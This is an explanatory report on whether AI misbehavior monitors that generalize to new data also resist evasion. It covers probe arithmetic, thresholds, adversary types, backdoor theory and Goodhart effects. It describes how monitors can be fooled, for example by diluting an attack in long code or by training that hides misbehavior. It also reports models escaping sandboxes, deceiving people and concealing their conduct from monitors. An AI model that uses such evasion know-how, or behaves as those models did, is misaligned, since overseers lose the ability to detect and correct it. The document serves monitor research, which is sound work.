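# Do AI misbehavior monitors that generalize to new data also resist adversaries who try to evade them?

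## What monitors are, and the two ways they can meet unfamiliar cases

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states for signs of misbehavior or misuse. Misuse comes from the user, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, while misbehavior comes from the model, such as lying to the person it works for or pursuing a task nobody gave it. Monitors matter more as models work unsupervised for long stretches. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) recounts how, in recent months, such models have escaped their sandboxes (the closed-off computers meant to contain them), hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people.

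Developers can't train a monitor on every case it will encounter, so they test it on data from a different source than its training data, such as a new topic, kind of lie, or model. A monitor that stays accurate on this data is said to generalize out of distribution (OOD) or, more loosely, to transfer. Unfamiliar cases also come from people trying to evade the monitor, who choose their cases deliberately. It is an open question whether success on the first kind of case predicts success on the second.

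Evidence from attack tests takes far more work to gather than evidence from transfer tests. A transfer test requires a labelled dataset and one pass of the model over it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) assembled such a dataset from 2,474 prompts in public collections. For the attack test in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), six red-teamers (people whose job is to attack a system and find its weaknesses) spent two months on successive versions of a single monitor and produced more than 100,000 attacks.

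Studies therefore often test monitors on new kinds of data, but rarely against determined attackers. Researchers often acknowledge this gap. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that caught 95 to 99 percent of a model's deceptive answers in settings unlike the monitor's training data, with a threshold that flagged 1 percent of unrelated chat. They still called its performance insufficient as a robust defence.

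### Probes and text monitors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token per layer.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To build a linear probe, the simplest kind, a researcher picks a layer, records the activations for a few hundred examples labelled good or bad, and fits a list of weights w and an offset b. The score for an activation x is then

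score = w · x + b

where w · x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. For a whole passage, a common choice is to average this score over all the tokens. The monitor raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

This arithmetic limits what such a monitor can detect. Tsatsos notes that the score changes only when x moves along the direction w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the activations can therefore change in the 4,095 dimensions at right angles to w without affecting the probe's score.

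Averaging over a whole prompt can also make a probe miss a short attack inside a long text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained an averaging probe on short prompts to detect requests for cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models. At its fixed threshold, the averaging probe flagged about 1 percent of short harmless prompts and missed 14 percent of short attacks. When the team attached attack requests to very long stretches of computer code, it missed 99 percent of them because the code diluted the average. A request of 100 tokens in a prompt of a million contributes only one ten-thousandth of the average. Probes that look for the highest-scoring stretch of text mostly fix this problem, and the design the team selected missed only 3 percent of the long attacks.

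A text monitor uses only the text of a conversation. It may be a trained classifier or a general language model instructed to rate how suspicious the conversation is. Text monitors draw on broad knowledge of the world, but they are expensive to run. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen traffic for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 percent to the computing cost. A probe adds almost no computing cost because it uses activations the model already computes.

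Text monitors also can't detect misbehavior that leaves no sign in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues show this with two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. One is telling the truth and the other is lying, but with the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same form. A probe on the activations ranked a lie above an honest denial 99.5 percent of the time.

### Ranking scores, thresholds and missed cases

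That last figure is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the most common measure in this literature. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is convenient for comparing monitors because it needs no threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which deals with medical classifiers, notes the drawback that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

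An operator has to pick a threshold, after which two error rates matter. The false positive rate is the share of good cases the monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of bad cases it misses.

A small example shows how much these can differ from AUROC. Suppose a monitor scores 100 good transcripts and 10 bad ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the good ones, 90 score below 0.40, nine score between 0.70 and 0.80, and one scores 0.95. Of the bad ones, one scores 0.97 and nine score 0.60. That makes 1,000 pairs of one good and one bad transcript. The bad transcript at 0.97 scores higher than all 100 good ones, and each of the nine at 0.60 scores higher than 90 of them, which adds 810 pairs. AUROC is therefore 910 out of 1,000, or 0.91, which looks good.

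Now suppose the operator can tolerate flagging 1 percent of good transcripts and so sets the threshold at 0.90. The monitor flags one good transcript and catches only one of the ten bad ones, a false negative rate of 90 percent. A threshold of 0.50 would catch all ten, but it would also flag 10 percent of good transcripts. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that would raise the number of daily false alarms from 10,000 to 100,000.

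A monitor can catch less misbehavior even when its AUROC stays the same. If every new transcript, good or bad, scores 0.30 lower, the order doesn't change and AUROC is still 0.91. But no transcript reaches the 0.90 threshold any more, so the monitor catches no misbehavior.

Real monitors can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low false-alarm rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. They set thresholds on real users' harmless prompts, aiming for 5 percent false alarms. On one published family of jailbreaks against Llama-2, a detector with an AUROC of 0.942 caught 11 percent of attacks, and a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.882 caught 0.2 percent. When they lowered the target to 1 percent, no detector that used the model's internals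 caught more than 42 percent of attacks on average over the twelve jailbreak families, though average AUROC reached 0.962.

The 11 percent case also shows why testers must fix the threshold before they see the test results. A small change in the threshold would have raised detection from 11 to 100 percent and false alarms from 5.4 to 7.6 percent, so a tester who chose the threshold afterwards could truthfully report either detection rate.

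The harmless data used to set the threshold also matters. When Tehabsim and colleagues used a tidy collection of written instructions to set one detector's threshold for a 5 percent false alarm rate, the rate on real chat was 12 to 27 percent. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, saw the false alarm rate rise from 5 percent to about 31 percent on safe prompts that contain alarming words. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, found that the best single threshold over its pooled datasets was 0.01, far below the usual 0.5, and that calibration changed with the data.

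A developer with live traffic can fix false alarms, because harmless conversations are plentiful and the developer can count how many the monitor flags. Misses are harder to fix because the bad cases a deployed monitor fails to flag are unlabeled. Any estimate of the false negative rate therefore depends on a guess about what bad cases will look like.

### Shifts nobody chose, and adversaries who search

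A natural shift is a change in the data that isn't intended to fool the monitor, such as users starting to write in Turkish, conversations getting longer, or the company replacing the model. An optimizing adversary is a person, program or training process that searches for misbehavior the monitor does not flag. A monitor is adversarially robust if it stays accurate when such an adversary chooses the inputs or the behavior, within stated limits. Under a natural shift, how often a monitor fails depends on how often ordinary data happens to include cases it misses, whereas an adversary deliberately searches for those cases.

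Many test sets fall somewhere in between. Cunningham and colleagues included about 2,500 prompts that red-teamers had written to attack other systems, without knowledge of the probes or access to them. A collection like this is a fixed attack set, meaning that the attacks were recorded in advance, with no feedback from the monitor under test. The jailbreaks in *Beyond AUROC* are of the same kind. An adaptive attack is one that somebody develops against the particular monitor. For a new monitor, a fixed attack set has more in common with a natural shift than with an adaptive attack, because nobody picked its contents to beat that monitor. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point and say that red-teaming the classifiers themselves is necessary.

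Adversaries also differ in their goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by these three traits, and the same classification is useful for attacks on monitors. Research on monitors often considers three types of adversary.

The most familiar adversary is a user who rewrites requests. This user can change only the input text, not the monitor or the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). They usually learn only whether the model answered or refused, and perhaps whether the account still works the next day. Tests can give attackers more help. In the two-month exercise above, the red-teamers could reset their own copy of the monitor's memory and start again, which a real company would be unlikely to offer. Someone with copies of both an open-weight model and its probe gets the most feedback, because they can compute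 the exact score of every attempt.

A training process is an unusual adversary because it has no intentions. Developers train models by rewarding some outputs over others. If they reward low monitor scores, the model is under training pressure. The monitor's score for every sample provides detailed feedback. Training can also change the model's weights, which changes both the text it writes and the activations behind that text. Developers hope the model will behave better, but it may instead behave just as badly in ways the monitor does not detect. They can also apply a weaker version of this pressure without noticing, by keeping whichever trained models score best on the monitor. To check the result, they need a held-out monitor that was not used in training.

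A model may also choose to hide its own conduct. It can change what it writes and does, but it cannot rewrite its weights in the middle of a conversation, and it can influence its activations only indirectly. It ordinarily gets no score back from the monitor, though it may have read about monitors during training or may infer from its surroundings that one is running. How well probes cope with such a model is unsettled. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim wrote in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* that it was unclear whether probes resist even simple counter-strategies from a deceptive assistant.

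A monitor's result against one of these adversaries does not show how it will perform against the others. For example, a probe could withstand every rewording a user can think of and still fail after training changes the activations it reads.

### What "transfers across models" can mean

Claims that a monitor transfers to new models need similar care, because researchers use the phrase for three different things.

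Sometimes they mean that one training recipe works on each model. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a single dataset of 163,016 transcripts to train a separate probe on each of several models. Success shows that many models carry usable information about lying, but not that a probe trained on one model would work on another. Probes trained with the same recipe can have nothing visibly in common. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared the weight vectors of probes trained the same way on four model families and found cosine similarities below 0.02 in absolute value, about what two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would typically give. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

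In other work, the probe stays on one host model and scores text that other models wrote. The host processes the transcript, and the probe uses the host's activations. This makes it easier to build datasets. In the *Telling FIBS* collection, for example, the models under study had written at most 3 percent of the transcripts themselves. However, the host's activations reflect how the host processes the text, so the probe has no access to what happened inside the model that wrote it. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) calls using the writing model's own activations "native access", and reports that it can help even in predicting how a model would respond to a hint it has not seen.

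The most demanding form of generalization is applying a probe trained on one model to another model's activations. This can work when the models are related. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two descendants of each, a chat model and a model further trained on a stronger system's reasoning. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027. However, in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, probes trained on the chat versions of Mistral and Llama scored 0.94 and 1.00 on those versions but 0.72 and 0.70 on their base models.

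Unrelated models need a translation step first, since they may have different numbers of activations, and even when they don't, the 500th activation in one has no connection with the 500th in the other. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each input by its angles to a shared set of reference examples, which gives every model the same coordinates. On average, their probes kept at least 85 percent of their above-chance AUROC on a new model, so 0.90 would become at least 0.84. Alpman and Altun instead fit a rotation between two models on 600 unlabelled sentences. This worked well for properties of the input, such as whether a request is unsafe, but less well for the model's own behavior. With one standard type of probe, AUROC for detecting sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user, fell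 from 0.82 to 0.62.

This last sense is closest to training pressure, because in both cases the activations change while the probe stays fixed. However, the weights of those successor models shifted naturally, without anyone training them to lower the probe's score.

### The candidate answers

One possible answer is that transfer is good evidence of robustness. A monitor that works on data unlike its training data must have learned to detect deception or harm itself, not some accident of the training set. An adversary would have to remove the deception or harm to fool it. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) offers some support for this last claim. It argues that strategic deception probably requires a model to represent both the truth and the fact that it is concealing the truth, and that suppressing such representations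 tends to damage the model's abilities.

Both steps are open to challenge. A monitor can transfer by relying on surface features that two datasets happen to share. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained lie detectors that reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. Where the detectors did transfer, the settings were superficially similar. Tsatsos's probes, which transferred easily between models, also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Even a monitor that tracks the real property on all ordinary data may rely on a correlate that an adversary can change while keeping the misbehavior.

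The opposite answer is that how well a monitor transfers to new data is no evidence of how well it resists evasion. A transfer score is an average over cases that nobody selected, but an adversary looks for the cases the monitor gets wrong. We can't tell from the average how many of those there are or how hard they are to find.

Another possibility is that transfer is necessary for resisting adversaries but not sufficient. If a monitor fails on longer conversations, an adversary can evade it just by making the conversation longer. Passing a transfer test rules out such easy evasions, but we still don't know how many others an adversary could find by searching. Transfer may not always be necessary, though, since a monitor might fail on Turkish and still resist an adversary who can't change the language.

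Scoring the same monitors on both kinds of test would help distinguish these answers. If transfer is good evidence of resistance to attack, the two rankings should roughly agree and the monitors that transfer best should survive attack. If it is no evidence, the rankings should be unrelated. If transfer is necessary but not sufficient for resistance, every monitor that transfers badly should fall to attack, along with some that transfer well. The answer could also differ between adversaries.

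## What theory says about average performance and the worst case

The candidate answers disagree about how a monitor's average performance relates to its worst-case performance against an adversary. Mathematicians have studied this relation for classifiers in general, mostly with image recognition in mind. Their results apply to monitors because a monitor is a classifier with two outputs, flag and don't flag.

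### Two kinds of risk

Write x for what the monitor reads, such as a transcript or a set of activations, and y for the correct label, good or bad. The loss is 1 if the monitor gets the label wrong and 0 if it gets it right. P is the distribution the training cases came from, and Q is some other distribution, such as next year's traffic. A transfer test estimates

risk on Q = E_Q[loss(x, y)]

where E_Q means the average over cases drawn from Q. A risk of 0.02 means that the monitor gets 2 percent of those cases wrong.

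An attack test aims at a different quantity. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write Δ for the set of changes δ that the adversary may make to a case. The correct label has to stay the same, so a harmful request must still be harmful after the change. Then

adversarial risk = E_P[max over δ in Δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

The adversary picks the most damaging allowed change for each case separately, and we then average over the cases. A case counts as an error if any allowed change fools the monitor. For text, x + δ means a reworded version of x.

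Adversarial risk is an upper limit on the risk under any natural shift that the allowed changes could produce. Suppose we can build Q by drawing cases from P and altering each one in some allowed way. The loss on each altered case is at most the loss under the worst allowed change to it, so the average over Q can't exceed the adversarial risk. If a monitor errs on at most 3 percent of cases under any rewording of up to 20 words, it also errs on at most 3 percent when users' changing habits alter each case by up to 20 words. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, note a version of this for linear models, where robustness to attacks of a given size implies robustness to shifts of that size in the average input. The limit doesn't cover shifts outside Δ, such as a switch to Turkish, which changes more than 20 words.

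The converse fails, because Q is only one of the many distributions that allowed changes could produce. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that adversarial risk equals the highest risk over a "ball" of distributions, which contains every distribution reachable by moving each case at most a fixed distance. The field of distributionally robust optimization designs models for the worst distribution in a ball, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the same equality. An adversary with a limit on each change is therefore exactly as damaging as the worst natural shift within that limit. A transfer test tries only one or a few distributions from the ball, so a bad result proves that the adversarial risk is high, but a good result doesn't show that it is low.

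Real shifts rarely keep every case within a fixed distance, so *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) uses the average distance μ that cases must move to turn P into Q. The risk on Q is then at most the adversarial risk for changes of size R, plus μ/R. The extra term covers cases that move further than R. Their share can't exceed μ/R, because the average distance would then be greater than μ.

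They also give a real example of how loose the limit can be. They fitted a model to data from 12 aircraft flights and tested it on four others. Its error rate was 1.4 percent on new data points from the original flights and 1.9 percent on data from the other four. They calculated a risk of between 4.8 and 12 percent against an adversary whose changes could be about as large as the usual differences between flights. The natural shift did much less damage than an adversary of the same strength could have done.

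### Ten thousand weak features

The gap can be far larger. Here is an example from Tsipras and colleagues with numbers filled in. A probe reads 10,000 activations. Each has a mean of +0.02 on bad cases and −0.02 on good cases, and they vary independently around that mean with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing from the sign of a single activation is right only 50.8 percent of the time.

The probe averages all 10,000 and flags the case if the result is above zero. Averaging leaves the mean at ±0.02 but divides the standard deviation by 100, the square root of 10,000, which reduces it to 0.01. The average for a bad case is therefore centred two standard deviations above zero. A normally distributed quantity falls more than two standard deviations below its mean 2.3 percent of the time, so the probe is right 97.7 percent of the time.

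If each activation shifts by 0.04, independently up or down with equal probability, the shifts nearly cancel. The average typically moves by 0.04/100 = 0.0004, much less than 0.02, and accuracy falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

If every activation again shifts by 0.04, but always down on bad cases and up on good ones, the shifts no longer cancel. The mean for bad cases falls from +0.02 to −0.02 and the mean for good cases rises from −0.02 to +0.02, so the probe is right only 2.3 percent of the time.

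Both tests moved each activation by the same small amount, one twenty-fifth of its standard deviation. The chosen shift lies along the probe's weight vector w, while a random shift is almost perpendicular to it. A tester who kept trying random directions would almost certainly never find the harmful one, because the chance that one set of coin tosses moves a typical bad case as far as the threshold is less than 1 in 10^500.

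Compare a second probe that reads one strong activation, with a mean of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Probe | No shift | Shift of 0.04, random directions | Shift of 0.04, chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages 10,000 weak activations | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Reads one strong activation | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.5% |

No test on ordinary or randomly shifted data could tell these two probes apart.

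Tsipras and colleagues' own version also shows that the monitor with the best score on ordinary data can be a poor choice against an adversary. They add one feature that gives the right answer 95 percent of the time and that the adversary can't flip. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95 percent accurate with or without an attack. They prove that any classifier that reaches 99 percent accuracy on ordinary data must rely so heavily on the weak features that its accuracy under attack is at most 19 percent.

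The example assumes that the adversary can change every feature freely, which is more realistic for a training process than for a user who can only write text. So the example shows how large the gap can get, but we'd need experiments to measure it for a real probe and adversary.

### What errors under random noise reveal

Random tests do carry some information about attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show that for a linear model, the error rate under random noise fixes the distance from an input to the nearest error:

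distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the noise's standard deviation in each dimension, μ is now the error rate under that noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so if the error rate is 1 percent at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, and random noise of this strength typically moves it a distance of 5.54. If 1 percent of random changes of that size cause an error, a deliberately chosen change less than a twentieth as large is enough to cause one. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe the same contrast in neural networks generally. Random noise must be very strong to fool most networks, but for virtually any input, some tiny chosen change will fool them.

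Neural networks aren't linear, but the image classifiers that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the formula. They also use a theorem that holds for any classifier: if the error rate under noise is μ, at least half of the noisy inputs are no farther from an error than the distance the formula gives. Frequent errors under noise therefore guarantee that errors are close by, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that rare errors are far away, because they can fill thin slivers that noise seldom hits and a search can still find. This fits the view that passing average-case tests is necessary but not sufficient for resisting attack.

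The formula also implies that better scores add little safety. Cutting the error rate under noise from 1 percent to one in a million increases the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to only 0.48. By this measure, a monitor that makes 10,000 times fewer errors on noisy data is about twice as hard to fool.

The results above apply to noise that changes an input slightly in every direction, and other natural shifts may behave differently. Ford and colleagues found that training image classifiers to resist attacks made them less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast. For a monitor, a new topic or language is arguably more like fog than like noise.

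### Features that generalize and are easy to manipulate

Treating transfer to new data as good evidence that a monitor resists evasion assumes that the monitor has learned something the adversary can't change without giving up the misbehavior. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to doubt this.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to point to the right label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful, non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robustly useful. Each of the 10,000 weak activations is such a feature, because its average y · f(x) falls from 0.02 to −0.02 under attack.

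Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether real classifiers rely on such features:

1. They took each training image and picked a wrong class for it at random, say "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. They altered the image very slightly, until an ordinary classifier took it for a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
3. They labelled it "cat" and trained a new classifier on a whole dataset made this way, in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person.
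4. They tested the new classifier on ordinary images with correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3 percent right on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would get 10 percent. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection, it got 87.9 percent. Classifiers trained on the normal data got 95.3 and 96.6 percent, respectively. Only the slight alterations had tied the altered images to their labels, so what an attacker manipulates must include patterns that help classify normal images.

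A monitor can depend on the same kind of pattern. Suppose dishonest answers run longer than honest ones in every dataset anyone has collected. A monitor that relied on length would then pass every transfer test, but a model could evade it by telling the same lies in fewer words.

This account may also explain why attacks often work on classifiers they weren't designed for. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on a similar mislabelled dataset. The kinds that learned most from it were also fooled most often by attacks built against the original classifier, presumably because they pick up the same non-robust features. If monitors behave this way, adding more may help less than expected. Three monitors that each miss 10 percent of attacks would jointly miss 0.1 percent if their misses were independent, but up to 10 percent if they share a weakness. A held-out monitor trained on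 the same data as the monitor it checks could have the same blind spots.

The experiment's test images came from the same collections as its training images, so it doesn't show that non-robust features generalize to images from a new source. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that not all attacks exploit features that generalize. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are flaws specific to one set of weights. Adding a second monitor should help much more against these bugs than against attacks on features that both monitors use.

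Some features that are easy to manipulate are also spurious, meaning that they predict the label only in the training data. A monitor that ignores these features should do better both on new data and against adversaries. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a mathematical link between two ways of training a model to ignore them. Invariant learning looks for features that support the same classifier across several datasets. Adversarial training alters the training inputs to fool the model and trains it to answer correctly anyway. When the alteration is the same for every input in a dataset, both methods amount to adding closely related penalties to ordinary training.

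The practical gain in their simplest test was small. They trained classifiers on images in which the background matched the object, then tested them on images with random backgrounds. Accuracy was 71.9 percent with ordinary training and 72.6 percent with their version of adversarial training. They also note that standard adversarial training uses small alterations, which are poorly suited to large real-world shifts. Methods that look for features that change between datasets cannot remove a feature like the one in the length example, because it holds in every dataset.

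### Repeated tries

So far we have assumed that the monitor checks each case once, but attackers can try again. Suppose a monitor misses 1 percent of bad cases and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that the monitor catches all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one miss is about 63 percent. Lowering that chance to 1 percent would require a monitor that misses only about one bad case in 10,000.

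Real attempts are seldom independent. If the attacker sends 100 near-copies of one request and the monitor treats them alike, it catches all of them or none, and the chance of a miss stays at 1 percent. In an intermediate case, 10 percent of attackers might work on topics where the monitor misses one attempt in ten, and the rest on topics where it misses nothing. The average miss rate is still 1 percent. Over 100 attempts, nearly everyone in the smaller group gets through at least once and nobody else does, so an attacker's overall chance of evading the monitor is about 10 percent.

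Feedback helps the attacker. Suppose an attacker learns from each failure, so that the chance of success rises by one percentage point per attempt, from 1 percent on the first to 10 percent on the tenth. The attacker then has a 43 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, compared with 10 percent if the chance stayed at 1 percent per attempt.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an attacker who finds one error can stop searching and repeat it. If the classifier never changes, its error rate on that attacker's inputs can reach 100 percent, however low its average error rate is.

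### Guarantees for classifiers that may abstain

The same work addresses this problem by letting the classifier decline to answer, which a monitor could do by referring a case to a person. The method first trains an ordinary classifier on labelled data. It then collects a batch of unlabelled test inputs and searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but often disagrees with it on the batch. Where the two disagree, the method abstains, because the training data doesn't establish which is right. It repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. If an attacker has sent one successful input a thousand times, the copies form a dense cluster that shows up in the batch.

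Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a classifier allowed to abstain can keep errors low on any test inputs while rarely abstaining on inputs like the training data. The guarantee covers both natural shifts and an adversary who has full knowledge of the original classifier. It is probably the best theoretical argument for using one tool for both problems.

But the conditions are demanding. The method has to see the batch of unlabelled test examples before it decides, and *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) repeats that such examples are provably necessary. The rule that makes a case good or bad must be the same in training and testing, and some classifier of the chosen type must follow that rule perfectly. If even the best classifier errs on 1 percent of cases, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions much below 10 percent,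 the square root of 1 percent.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data. The guaranteed rate shrinks like the square root of d/n, where n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the type of classifier is. For a linear probe on 4,096 activations, d is 4,097. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million examples would give a rate of about 6 percent, and 10,000 examples would give about 64 percent, which is too high to be useful. Researchers often train probes on a few hundred examples.

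The method has no fixed limit on how often it abstains after a shift. If the new inputs look nothing like the training data, it may refer all of them to a person. That would be fine if the inputs were attacks, but not if they came from a million ordinary users who had started writing in Turkish.

### What black-box testing can't certify

Black-box testing, in which the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, can't in general establish whether a monitor resists evasion, even if the tests include attacks as well as new datasets. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

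They imagine a customer who pays a dishonest firm to train a classifier. The firm adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Ordinary inputs practically never contain one, but when an input does, the check changes the classifier's output. With the key, the firm can slightly change any input to get whatever output it likes.

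Without the key, finding even one input on which the tampered and honest classifiers differ is as hard as forging a signature. The tampered classifier therefore has the same accuracy and transfer scores as the honest one, and testers' attacks will do no better against it, but the firm can use the key to evade it every time.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The trainer is malicious.
- One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe this but haven't proved it.
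- The tester has limited computing power.
- The tester can't look inside the classifier. The construction makes no effort to hide the signature check from someone who can.

A second construction survives full inspection of the weights, but it covers only two simple kinds of network and relies on other assumptions about which problems are hard.

A clean record on black-box tests can't prove robustness on its own, because a classifier with no security against one attacker can have the same record. This doesn't suggest that a monitor a company trains for itself contains a backdoor, but proving the monitor robust would require something more than these tests, such as knowledge of how the trainer built it or a safeguard that operates while it runs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyze one such safeguard, which averages the classifier's output over many slightly altered copies of the input. It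 guarantees protection only against changes below a chosen size, and accuracy falls as that size grows.

An attacker who can only tamper with the labels of some training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that if training can install a hidden trigger from labelled examples, the same training can learn the trigger from them. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the process and recover the trigger. However, representative examples are hard to get because the attacker wants to keep the trigger secret.

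### Chance error, Goodhart effects and deliberate gaming

Choosing cases by a monitor's score can make the score misleading, even with no attacker. Transfer tests measure a different problem, chance error, in which a monitor misses some cases that nobody chose using its score.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop working once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. All four are easy to illustrate with a developer who trains many models and favors those with low monitor scores.

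- **Regressional.** The score is partly true conduct and partly random error, so the model with the lowest score has probably also been lucky. If conduct and error vary equally and both follow normal distributions, only half of its apparent advantage is real. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates this as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because one can correct for it statistically.
- **Extremal.** Heavy selection produces unusual models, for which the link between score and conduct no longer holds. Tests on typical models give little warning of this.
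- **Causal.** The score depends on something that accompanies good conduct without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may go along with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on a score that rewards length then gives longer answers that are no better.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody knows about the measure and games it.

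Only the last of these is deliberate, as when a user rewrites requests or a model hides its conduct. A training process that rewards low scores can produce the other three effects. A transfer test helps with some of them, because it shows how large the chance errors are and can expose a causal problem if the misleading correlation breaks in the new data.

The harm from selection depends on the monitor's largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, heavy selection does little harm. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, then better scores go with worse results among the top scorers. The same selection can therefore do much more harm with one monitor than with another that has the same average error. AUROC would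 hardly reveal this difference, since a few enormous errors among thousands of cases barely change it.

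## Evidence from image classifiers tested on both

Researchers have tested hundreds of image classifiers on both natural shifts in the data and attacks, but few have done the same for monitors. Trained classifiers are free to download, and the field has standard sets of unusual photographs and standard attack programs, which makes these tests easier to run. The main comparisons date from 2020 to 2022, and later work has mostly refined them.

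### New photographs and attacks

Taori, Dave and colleagues made the largest early comparison in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), testing 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They called a shift natural if the test images were unmodified and synthetic if somebody had altered existing images to test classifiers. The natural shifts included a new test set collected in the same way as the original (ImageNetV2), household objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet) and video frames. The synthetic shifts included attacks designed to fool a particular classifier, but also blur, fog and noise, which are not designed to do so.

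Raw accuracy on the new images can mislead. Suppose classifier A falls from 80 to 75 percent and classifier B from 90 to 76. B is still slightly more accurate, but it lost 14 points and A lost only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore used ordinary classifiers to work out what accuracy on the shifted images usually goes with a given accuracy on the standard test. They then defined

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy predicted from the standard test

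If classifiers that score 80 percent on the standard test usually score 72 percent on the shifted images, A's effective robustness is 3 points.

They then checked whether the classifiers that held up best under attack also had high effective robustness on natural shifts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two kinds of robustness rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to attacks | Correlation with robustness to blur, noise and similar changes |
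|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.26 | −0.01 |
| Video frames, first collection | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Video frames, second collection | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Even the highest figure for attacks, 0.36, means that robustness to attacks accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in effective robustness.

Adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on attacked images, helped in a few cases. One test used up to 20 near-identical neighbours of each video frame and counted the classifier as wrong if it misclassified any of them. Adversarially trained classifiers beat their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points in one video collection and 4.9 in the other. This test resembles an attack more than most natural tests do, because the changes are tiny and only the worst one counts.

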